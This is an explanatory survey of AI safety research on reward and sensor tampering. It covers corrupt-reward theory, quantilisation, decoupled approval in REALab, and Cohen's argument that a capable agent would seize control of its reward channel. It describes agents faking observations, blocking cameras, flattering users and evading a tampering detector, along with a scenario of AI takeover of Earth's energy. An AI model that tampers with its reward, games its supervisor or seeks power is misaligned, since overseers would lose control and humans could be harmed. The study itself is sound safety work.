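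For any permitted action, averaging the agent's later beliefs over the rewards it might see gives back its original beliefs:

Σ_r B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s) C(u | s, r) = C(u).

The value of the action then simplifies to

V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) C(u) u(s).

The reward no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by making it look high. Losing with accurate sensors is now worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, and the program prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. They adapted the principle from Armstrong, who calls it conservation of expected ethics.

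With this rule, the designer does not have to list the ways in which an agent might alter its sensors. But the rule compares probabilities, so it allows some alterations. Suppose the chess program thought its two utility functions equally likely, and could rewire its sensors to swap +1 and −1. After a loss, each reward would still have probability ½, so the rule would allow the swap even though the program would then always infer the wrong utility function. The program gains nothing from the swap if it takes only one action, but it might if it takes several, like the chess program in the previous section that swaps its two possible goals before learning which side it will play. Everitt and Hutter leave the extension to several steps open.

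They tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3. The ordinary agent always chose sensors stuck at +3, the highest possible reward. Under most settings, the rule allowed the other agent to choose only states with accurate sensors.

The rule needs a C that agrees with B whenever the sensors are accurate, but designers may not be able to tell from a neural network's internal state when the sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest running the agent in a few situations where the sensors are certainly accurate and solving for C from the rewards the agent predicts there. Two well-chosen states were enough in the toy problem, which had ten candidate utility functions. Whether a good approximation would be enough in a realistic case is an open question.

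The candidate utility functions can also give the agent a reason to tamper with its sensors. One possible function equates utility with whatever the sensors show, so its value is highest when they are stuck at the maximum. No reward could be evidence against this function, because it fits every reading, true or false. Everitt and Hutter can allow only utility functions that ignore the state of the sensors, or hope that candidates that depend on the sensors start with too little probability to matter. The same problem applies to any agent that values states of the world, since its sensors are part of the world.

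### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues treat the problem with causal influence diagrams. They give the agent and the implemented reward function the same partial view of the world,

O_t = O(S_t; Θᴼ_t),

where S_t is the state and Θᴼ_t stands for settings that determine how the observation depends on it. In the camera robot's case, the settings would include whether the lens is covered. Tampering means pushing them outside their intended range.

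The example is another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, in which the agent sees only the four tiles above and to its right. The reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in the goal area when the agent last observed it. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and another adds a fake rock. These fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The grid contains one real diamond, but the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area.

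The diagram contains the path

action → observation settings → observation → reward,

so, by Claim 6, a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs of its reward function. Judging the future by the present reward function does not remove this path. In principle, an agent might judge the future through its present, honest camera settings too. But a reward program takes data as its input, so the agent can run it on imagined data, while the camera takes the whole world as its input and is much harder to query in this way.

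Sharing a view with the reward function gives the agent some reason to keep its observations accurate. The diagram has a second path, from the observation to the agent's next action and on to later rewards, because the agent needs to see in order to act well. Fake diamonds across the whole view could hide the way to the goal area. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could tape pictures to that camera and keep its own view clear. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent has the same advantage, because it can falsify the reward without changing the rest of the observation. But a shared view only weakens the incentive to falsify observations. In the grid, the agent still does best by blocking its view, since it can reach the goal area without seeing it clearly.

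### Rewarding the whole history

Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is to let the reward depend on everything the agent has done and observed, as Dewey's utility functions do. Claim 7 states that if a deterministic policy reliably performs the task, some reward function of this kind avoids input tampering. The proof is that a full history shows whether the agent has followed that policy so far, so the reward function can give reward only while the agent keeps following it. In the grid, it could reward the agent only for taking one step up, then stepping to the right, and then stopping. The agent would get no reward for collecting fake diamonds, because that requires other moves.

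A designer who could write this reward function could program the moves directly. Reinforcement learning is meant to let the designer specify only how to recognise success and leave the agent to find a way of achieving it, possibly one the designer had not thought of. Claim 7 therefore shows that the right function exists, but not that finding it is easier than solving the task.

This remedy also does not stop the agent from replacing its reward function, because the old function can no longer penalize the agent once a new one replaces it. Everitt and colleagues propose combining the remedy with one of the approaches designed to prevent reward function tampering, such as having the agent evaluate future outcomes with its current reward function.

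### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

The alternative builds on Hibbard's proposal. An agent that plans ahead has a predictive model, which summarises its history in a belief state B_t and uses this to forecast observations. The belief state might be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. The reward becomes

R(B_t; Θᴿ),

with Θᴿ as the settings of the reward function. The fake diamonds now raise the reward only if they change what the agent believes about the real ones. An agent that remembers taping them to the lens has no reason to believe in them.

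A reward function that depends on an agent's beliefs works only if it interprets them correctly. Suppose one predictive model represents 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from the first model to the second, a reward function designed for the first would reward the opposite behaviour, even though nothing in the world had changed. Tampering or ordinary training could cause such a switch.

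The agent's objective can therefore change over time, as it does when someone corrects a reward function, so the same two responses to time-inconsistency are possible. An agent that plans around such changes may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8). It could then resist training that would make its predictions more accurate, unless the reward function were updated to match. An agent that ignores future changes to its objective has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

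Under Claim 9, the encoding of beliefs remains stable, so a designer could in principle learn to read it. If the reward function still assigns the wrong reward to some belief states, the agent may seek out those states, which is specification gaming with beliefs in place of sensor readings. Belief states contain no more information than the history they summarise, but they are shorter and include everything the agent uses to plan. Experiments are needed to determine whether they make rewards easier to design.

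Everitt and colleagues combine this design with the earlier one for reward function tampering. At step k, the agent uses its current predictive model to form each future belief state and its current reward function to evaluate it. It plans as if neither would change. If the assumptions hold, it has no instrumental goal to tamper with the reward function or its inputs.

The agent's beliefs must also include the facts that matter for the task. A model trained to predict observations keeps track of something only if it could affect what the agent sees later. In the grid, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by trying to add a fifth picture, so tracking the real diamond's location helps the model predict later observations. The reward function can also help by giving reward only once the evidence is clear, which encourages the agent to look. But if the pictures were permanent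 and covered everything, the real diamond would not affect any future observation. The model could then lose track of the diamond without making worse predictions, and a reward based on the agent's beliefs could not depend on the diamond's location.

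## Why an agent cannot always learn which rewards are false

Value reinforcement learning and direct learning both treat what the agent receives as evidence about the task, and both need a designer who knows how that evidence relates to the intended reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues ask how well an agent can do when the designer lacks this knowledge and the agent doesn't know which of its rewards are false.

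### Corrupt reward processes

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. Each state s has an intended reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which they call the true reward. C turns it into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

The subscript means that C can alter rewards differently in each state. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C then changes any intended reward to 1 in the shower and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged. This is a worse problem than random noise, which would average out over many visits, because the robot observes a reward of 1 every time it is in the shower.

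The model does not specify why the two rewards differ, so it covers both the circling boat and a robot that hijacks its reward channel. In the model, the agent always knows which state it is in, and the corruption in a given state never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's own actions change the corruption, for example when it builds itself a delusion box.

The agent knows only that its process belongs to some class M. Its regret in a process μ over t steps is the intended reward it loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows μ:

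Reg(μ, π, t) = max_π′ G(μ, π′, t) − G(μ, π, t).

G is the expected total of the intended reward. The worst-case regret, Reg(M, π, t), is the highest regret that policy π has in any process in the class.

### Two worlds with the same observations

Suppose rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function. The no-free-lunch theorem states that every policy π then satisfies

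Reg(M, π, t) ≥ ½ max_π̌ Reg(M, π̌, t).

Even the best policy therefore has a worst case at least half as bad as that of the worst policy.

A robot that can stand in either the shower or the kitchen shows why an agent cannot always learn which rewards are false. In one possible world its sensor works, and in another the sensor reports the opposite of every intended reward.

| Place | Observed reward | Intended reward if the sensor works | Intended reward if the sensor inverts |
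|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower, it earns a true reward of 70 in the first world and 30 in the second. The best policy for each world earns 100, so the robot's regrets are 30 and 70. However it divides its time, the two regrets add up to 100, so the larger is at least 50, half of the worst possible regret. Even a capable agent could not tell the worlds apart by experimenting, because every experiment has the same result in both.

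The general proof builds such a pair from any process μ. The second process, its mirror, replaces each intended reward r with 1 − r and adjusts the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. A policy that earns a total intended reward of G over t steps in μ therefore earns t − G in the mirror process. Let H and L be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in μ. The policy's regret is H − G in μ and (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L in the mirror process. These regrets add up to H − L, the largest regret possible in μ, so the larger of the two is at least half of H − L. Choosing the μ with the largest H − L gives the theorem.

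A similar limit applies even without corruption if the agent has to do well under a wide enough range of possible goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctoral thesis by Alexander Turner, gives an example with two states and two candidate goals, each of which rewards a different state. Alternating between the states loses half of the attainable value under either goal, and no policy does better in the worst case.

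Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, since observed rewards provide no information about intended ones if every kind of corruption is possible. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that designers need to state which kinds of corruption they are ruling out.

### Why limited corruption is not enough

In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues assume that designers can guarantee correct rewards in some set of safe states, such as the laboratory where the robot was built, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They considered limiting the size of each error instead, but the shower example violates any such limit, because the observed reward there is 1 when the intended reward may be 0.

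They then make the task easier by assuming that the agent can reach every state and stay in any state, and that high intended rewards are common among the risky states. For any threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of these states have an intended reward below δ.

Even so, an ordinary reward maximiser can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose an agent observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 in ten risky states, at most two of which are corrupt. It settles in the state where it observes 1.0. But the true reward there could be 0.1, and the state where it observes 0.1 could have a true reward of 1. In that case, the agent loses 0.9 at every step. With n risky states, the loss per step in this construction is 1 − 1/n.

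An agent that maximises expected intended reward, and uses the observed reward only as evidence, can do equally badly. It may distrust the state showing 1.0 and prefer the one showing 0.8, but then it fails if the 0.8 is false. Once it has seen every reward, no action gives it more evidence. So an agent with no motive to deceive itself can settle permanently in a state with a false reward.

### Reports from other states

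In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If a corrupt state shows a high reward, the agent has no other observation to check it against. With decoupled feedback, the agent in state s can instead receive a report about the reward of another state s′.

Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt.

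| Feedback | Report received in state 1 | Report received in state 2 | Possible intended rewards of states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean that both states had given false reports, which the assumption rules out.

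Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn every intended reward when each state's reward is reported from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. A safe state's report is always correct. Without a safe state, at most q of the reports are wrong, so the majority is right. If two states may be corrupt, for example, the agent needs reports from five. In the proof, the agent explores at random until it has received every report, so the bound on the learning time grows exponentially with the time needed to travel between distant states. An agent that maximises expected intended reward then has an average regret per step that tends to zero.

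Some ways of teaching an agent fit these conditions better than others. Stories can describe almost any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere, so many states can provide reports. A person can carefully evaluate situations while the agent is in the laboratory, which is a safe state. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a person's goals from their actions, is a borderline case. Those actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states, so an agent that misperceives them in one place may get no contrary evidence anywhere else.

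The majority argument also assumes that a corrupt state distorts only the reports the agent receives in that state. If a supervisor wrongly believes that showers are good for robots, the agent may receive the same false report in every state. Everitt and colleagues concede that such mistakes need different assumptions.

An agent must also use the extra evidence correctly. Nik Khah (2026) tested this in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* with a game in which one of two buttons pays a point. After round 4, the reported results reverse, either because the payouts have swapped or because the reporter has started to lie. The reports are identical in both cases, so Nik Khah added a verified record of one round's actual result, which shows which explanation is correct.

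Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 language model, identified the lying reporter every time. But it also called an honest reporter a liar in 38 percent of cases where the payouts had not changed, and in 58 percent where they had. The second figure is less reliable because the model sometimes answered those prompts wrongly even when they contained the answer. When it had to choose between two new buttons in a separate prompt, the model mostly trusted the reporter, even in games where it had correctly identified the reporter as a liar. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so newer models that can reason at length may do better.

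### Choosing at random among the good options

Decoupled feedback is often hard to obtain, but quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, needs only the ordinary reward. A quantilising agent chooses at random among the options that look good enough, instead of taking the one that looks best. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

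Suppose N states pass the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, with an intended reward of 0 at worst, and the rest are worth at least δ. The agent therefore earns at least δ(1 − q/N) per step on average. Since no policy earns more than 1, its regret per step is at most

1 − δ(1 − q/N).

A higher threshold makes each honest option more valuable but leaves fewer of them. In the easy environments described above, N is at least (1 − δ)|S|, where |S| is the number of states. The best threshold is then δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives a regret per step of at most

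1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. If two states in ten are corrupt, it is 0.69, a modest improvement on the 0.9 in the earlier example.

Randomness helps because a maximiser tends to pick states with falsely high rewards. It would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random. But adding random actions to an ordinary learner is not enough. In one example, a single action leads to an honest state with a reward slightly below 1, and many actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. A learner that sometimes acts at random still spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser picks each state with equal probability.

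The guarantee is much weaker when the agent cannot collect reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues give a general version of the agent, which chooses among policies that get their reward from different states. If the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards, δ has to be close to 0, and the bound then allows regret close to 1. The agent would also have to estimate the value of every policy, so this version is not practical.

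They tested the simple version on a grid with 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, each goal tile was worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average intended reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
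| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The quantiliser did much better than Q-learning, but its results varied widely because each run depended on which tile it picked. The formula gives δ = 0.8 for this grid, but the quantiliser did badly at that threshold when there was only one goal tile. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because high rewards are rare on the grid. Still, an agent that chose between the goal tile and the corrupt one with equal probability should have averaged 0.45, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain the shortfall.

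Later writers have doubted that quantilisation would be useful in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, cautions that raising the threshold appears to improve performance while adding risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. A quantilising agent also has no particular reason to build agents that quantilise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects that optimising less strongly would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure.

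### Feedback made of movable blocks

In the 25-tile grid, the experimenters declared one tile corrupt. Kumar and colleagues wanted corruption to arise from the physics of the agent's world, so they built REALab, a platform for three-dimensional simulations in which an agent moves around and collects apples. All feedback passes through objects called registers. A typical register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis represents the reward. The agent can push or carry these blocks like other objects. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every later reading.

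The corrupt feedback MDP, the model behind REALab, allows feedback other than rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action and can send a query, such as "how good would this other action be?" The answer may be corrupted on its way back, depending on the state of the world when it arrives.

Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a valid but incomplete unit test. If a design tampers in REALab, nobody should trust it in the real world, but passing is weaker evidence because REALab allows only a few kinds of tampering. In some experiments, they had to move the registers closer to the apples because the agents otherwise did not explore enough to discover that they could tamper.

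### Separating the rated action from the chosen one

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used REALab to test a version of decoupled feedback. Its agents learn from approval, a supervisor's rating that already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. Each agent therefore maximises only the next rating and has no reason to set up opportunities for later tampering.

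Decoupled approval adds a second precaution. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and only the rated action becomes more or less likely.

Suppose collecting apples deserves a rating of 1 and pushing the register deserves 0, but a push adds 10 to whatever rating the register holds. An ordinary approval learner receives a rating of 1 for collecting and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. Now suppose a decoupled learner currently chooses each action half the time. Whichever action it requests a rating for, it has a 50 percent chance of pushing the register at the same time, which adds 5 to the rating on average. Its average rating is 6 for collecting and 5 for pushing, so it learns to collect apples.

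Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to a rating whichever action the query concerns. Let v(k) be the correct rating of the queried action k, and b the amount added. The policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the observed rating times ∇log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the average change is

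E[(v(k) + b) ∇log π(k)] = E[v(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[b] E[∇log π(k)].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. The corruption therefore does not affect the average change.

The same idea needs a correction in Q-learning. The policy sometimes favours pushing during training, and the agent is then more likely both to push and to ask about pushing. Its queries about pushing therefore coincide with inflated ratings, even though asking has no effect on the register. Checking only for a causal path from the queried action to the corruption would miss this problem. Uesato and colleagues correct it by giving larger updates to actions that the agent seldom asks about. In a two-action test, the agent rated the desired action higher on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, compared with 15 without it.

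In the main REALab task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the correct feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
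| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate is roughly how often agents tamper by accident. Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval alone. The plain approval agents collected apples and tampered only when a register happened to be within reach. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

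The detector stopped 98 percent of episodes by a standard agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without being caught in 46 percent of episodes.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards, so its ratings were almost ideal. In a second task, the supervisor also penalised tampering, and both kinds of policy gradient agent tampered in only 1 percent of episodes. Decoupling therefore mattered most when the supervisor could not recognise tampering.

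### When the agent can influence the supervisor

Like this design, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on a far-sighted approval of each action and ignores later rewards. Instead of using a separate query, it requires that the approval not depend on the action's observed consequences. In one test, an ordinary agent blocked a camera so that it could score twice, while the MONA agent did not. Hacking over several steps could return when the approval depended on outcomes.

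Both methods demand a lot from the supervisor, who has to judge actions without seeing their results. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way will not learn excellent strategies that its supervisor cannot understand, and that the agent still has an incentive to make the supervisor think an action will turn out well.

The main objection to relying on decoupled feedback is that the agent can influence the person who gives it, since that person usually lives in the world the agent affects. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. The user's later answers will reflect this change whatever the assistant asks about. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which recommendation algorithms changed how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes, although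 most large studies of political polarisation have found only mild effects.

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise their own ratings. Suppose that when an assistant flatters its user, the user's rating of flattery rises by 10 but the rating of useful work doesn't change. The correct rating is 0 for flattery and 1 for work. If the assistant flatters half the time, its queries about flattery return 5 on average and its queries about work return 1, so it learns to flatter. If it flatters less than a tenth of the time, work still gets the higher average rating. Decoupling can therefore keep a rare self-aggrandising action from becoming more frequent, but it may not correct one that is already common.

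If designers collected all the feedback before the agent acts, the agent would have little chance to influence the people who give it. But Kumar and colleagues expect realistic systems to alternate between acting, collecting data and learning, so the agent would already have affected the people who give each round of feedback.

Language models can also shape their feedback without changing anyone's mind. Developers often train them on human judgements of their own answers. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) argues that this can reinforce an unwanted bias, such as promoting a brand, if the biased answers also tend to be better. This can happen even if raters always judge quality correctly and the model doesn't know it is being trained.

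## The argument that a capable agent will take control of its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable agent that cannot tell false rewards from true ones would interfere with its reward channel. It would experiment on its reward, discover that it can control the number it receives, and then take whatever resources it could to keep that number high. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford at the time, defends the argument at length in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

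### A perfect measure and a camera

To set aside the difficulty of measuring what people want, suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

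After a while, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. On the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number that the camera sees. By Bayes' rule,

P(proximal | history) / P(distal | history) = [P(proximal) / P(distal)] × [P(history | proximal) / P(history | distal)].

The last factor is 1 as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, so experience doesn't change the agent's initial preference between the two hypotheses.

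The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward then follows the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No experiment could refute the other hypothesis in favor of the distal one, because the agent only observes the reward that arrives. Everitt and Hutter encountered the same problem with a candidate utility function that equates utility with whatever the sensors show.

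Cohen dislikes calling this behaviour "specification gaming" because the term suggests that a more careful designer could have prevented it. The box is a perfect specification, but its number still has to reach the agent through some physical process.

### Six assumptions

The argument has six assumptions, given here in paraphrase.

| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does. | The agent thinks of both explanations of its reward. |
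| 2. An advanced agent planning under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. | It tests the explanations if the answer is worth having. |
| 3. An advanced agent probably has no large built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis. | It does not dismiss the proximal hypothesis untested. |
| 4. A test costs little according to either hypothesis. | It goes ahead with the test. |
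| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. | Some plan would give the agent lasting control of its reward. |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in any game that can be won. | People cannot stop the plan. |

Many trained systems seem to work without a hypothesis about where reward comes from. They repeat the kinds of action that training reinforced. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, but asks us to imagine an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to use the first rounds of each game to work out what earns points. He expects some economically valuable work to require this kind of learning.

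Rational testing is not inevitable either, and Cohen lists it as an assumption partly because he has designed an agent that violates it. He expects ordinary progress to produce agents that weigh the value of information, because they earn more reward than agents that don't. Even these agents would not necessarily test everything. An agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other, and cares only about its next five rewards, should not test them.

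How much an agent gives up to run a test depends on what it can do. The test with the sheet of paper sacrifices about as little as any test could. If the distal hypothesis is right, the box goes on showing the same number and the agent loses only a moment. If the proximal hypothesis is right, a paper with "1" on it yields the maximum reward. A chess program, however, has perhaps twenty moves to choose from and no obvious way to use them to learn whether anything besides winning brings reward. Cohen replies that an agent acting in the real world has a huge number of options, and only one of them needs to be a test that sacrifices little.

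### From the camera to the world's energy

An agent that has run the test will try to maximise the number that the camera sees. Putting a sheet of paper over the lens would work until somebody removed it. An agent that plans far enough ahead gains from any reduction in the risk of interruption, even one that raises its chance of a million years of full reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Its objective doesn't penalise using energy. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter mention asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as risks to the camera, and conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth. If the agent won, people would have no energy left to grow food.

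The interviewer objects that rewriting a line of its own code sounds much easier for an agent than taking over the world. Cohen answers that an agent that merely set its reward register to the maximum would expect someone to notice and shut it down. Even if the register is what matters, the agent has to secure the computer that contains it. For the same reason, he doubts that an agent too weak to take over would do anything that looked bad. This makes the argument hard to test, because it predicts that weaker agents will behave well if they can foresee being shut down.

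Large, capable groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed. Cohen agrees that conquering the world is very hard, but his claim is about agents far more capable than people. He thinks such agents could plausibly be eighty years away, though he considers that unlikely. The fifth assumption also puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a takeover is impossible. This default is debatable, but it gives designers the goal of creating a setting in which some argument does rule out a takeover.

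Cohen doubts that other advanced agents would stop an agent from taking control of its reward, because he thinks they would have the same incentive to control their own. The most capable agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This reply works only if the guards also satisfy the argument's early assumptions. A guard that merely imitated a careful person might refuse the offer. Designers could instead reward one agent for thwarting another, but Cohen compares the result to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides and hoping that the balls collide above the basket every time.

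### Can a prior favour the intended hypothesis?

The third assumption fails for the chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes planet Earth, a computer simulating a chess game, and that computer's record of who won. An agent that prefers simple explanations would assume the first. Cohen accepts this but points out that an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs few extra details to represent the proximal hypothesis.

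A rough calculation shows how strong the bias has to be. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability p, expects to gain g per step by exploiting it if it is true, plans n steps ahead without discounting, and would pay a total cost c for the test. The test is worthwhile if

p × g × n > c.

Let p be one in a billion and g be 0.5. With five steps remaining, the agent expects to gain 0.0000000025, so almost any expected loss deters it. With a trillion steps remaining, it expects to gain 500. If the prior halves with each extra binary digit in a hypothesis, odds of a billion to one correspond to about 30 extra digits, which is less than four characters of ordinary computer text. A bias that protects a short-sighted agent may therefore not protect a far-sighted one.

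In the interview, one of the hosts suggests building up the bias in training. The designers could cover the box with paper a few times and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. But that message also has to arrive through a channel, perhaps a button. The agent can then suppose that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This makes the proximal hypothesis more complicated and leaves the distal one unchanged, so enough additions of this kind might lead the agent to ignore the proximal hypothesis. Cohen would like people to investigate whether this could work.

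An agent that no longer receives rewards cannot run the test, so it stays uncertain. If it still maximises expected reward, its best plan may be to keep a "1" in front of the camera while also improving the world. The counterfactual learner described earlier is in a similar position, because its safe policy never covers the lens. Such an agent would serve people to some extent, but might still use a lot of resources to guard the camera.

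Even certainty about the distal hypothesis would not rule out power-seeking, because the agent might want control to make sure the world stays good. If the box were perfect, the result of its taking control would be good by definition. Cohen notes that if the reward instead came from a person reporting their satisfaction, a takeover might be self-defeating, because the person might not be satisfied with it.

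### Is reward what a trained agent aims at?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training is unlikely to produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He rejects the picture of an agent that works out what brings reward and then pursues it. Turner developed the idea in conversations with Quintin Pope.

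On this view, reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to adjust a network, strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's computations when it is rewarded mostly concern trash, so training strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button causes the adjustments, but this gives it no reason to press the button. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button could train it to care about the button and stop putting trash away. The agents Omohundro describes protect their goals for the same reason.

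The textbook theorems showing that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward assume that the learner explores thoroughly, but an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. Turner also rejects the argument that training selects for agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training level is the only red object, training also favours agents that seek red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible.

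In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano replies that a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will come to favour it. Steve Byrnes points out that reward and task completion may coincide in an agent's early experience, in which case it could come to care about either or both. If it cares about the task, it may deliberately avoid experiences that would change this. Byrnes therefore claims only that an agent won't *necessarily* maximise reward. Lukas Finnveden finds this outcome less plausible if reward always deviates a little from the task. With human ratings, for example, an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

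Cohen asks how an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. He suggests reconsidering the game-playing agent without using the word "reward". To learn an unfamiliar game, the agent must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what counts as success. His argument applies to any policy that does this well, whatever its deeper motives, because the policy can interfere with the observation. He sees no real difference between an agent that "just wants to win at chess" and one that believes reward comes only from winning at chess. In his terms, both have a very strong bias towards the distal hypothesis. He considers evolution a slow optimiser that can learn only from real lives. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can try out policies in situations that have not yet occurred.

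Cohen's answer shows that a capable agent often has to pay attention to reward, but not that it would want a false one. A player can use the score to learn the rules of a new game and still have no interest in getting a score by cheating. The third assumption is meant to settle whether trained agents resemble that player. Cohen asks which hypotheses an agent finds plausible, while Turner asks which computations training has strengthened. The answer depends on the training, so neither can settle the question by argument alone.

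Turner and Cohen also have different agents in mind. Turner's essay is about policy gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. He grants that AIXI would take control of its reward, but doubts that real trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong essay, adds that an agent whose training ends before deployment then chooses actions without learning from feedback, whereas an agent that never stops learning keeps doing both. Cohen's argument applies most directly to the second kind of agent.

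Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent would acquire other goals before it learned what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

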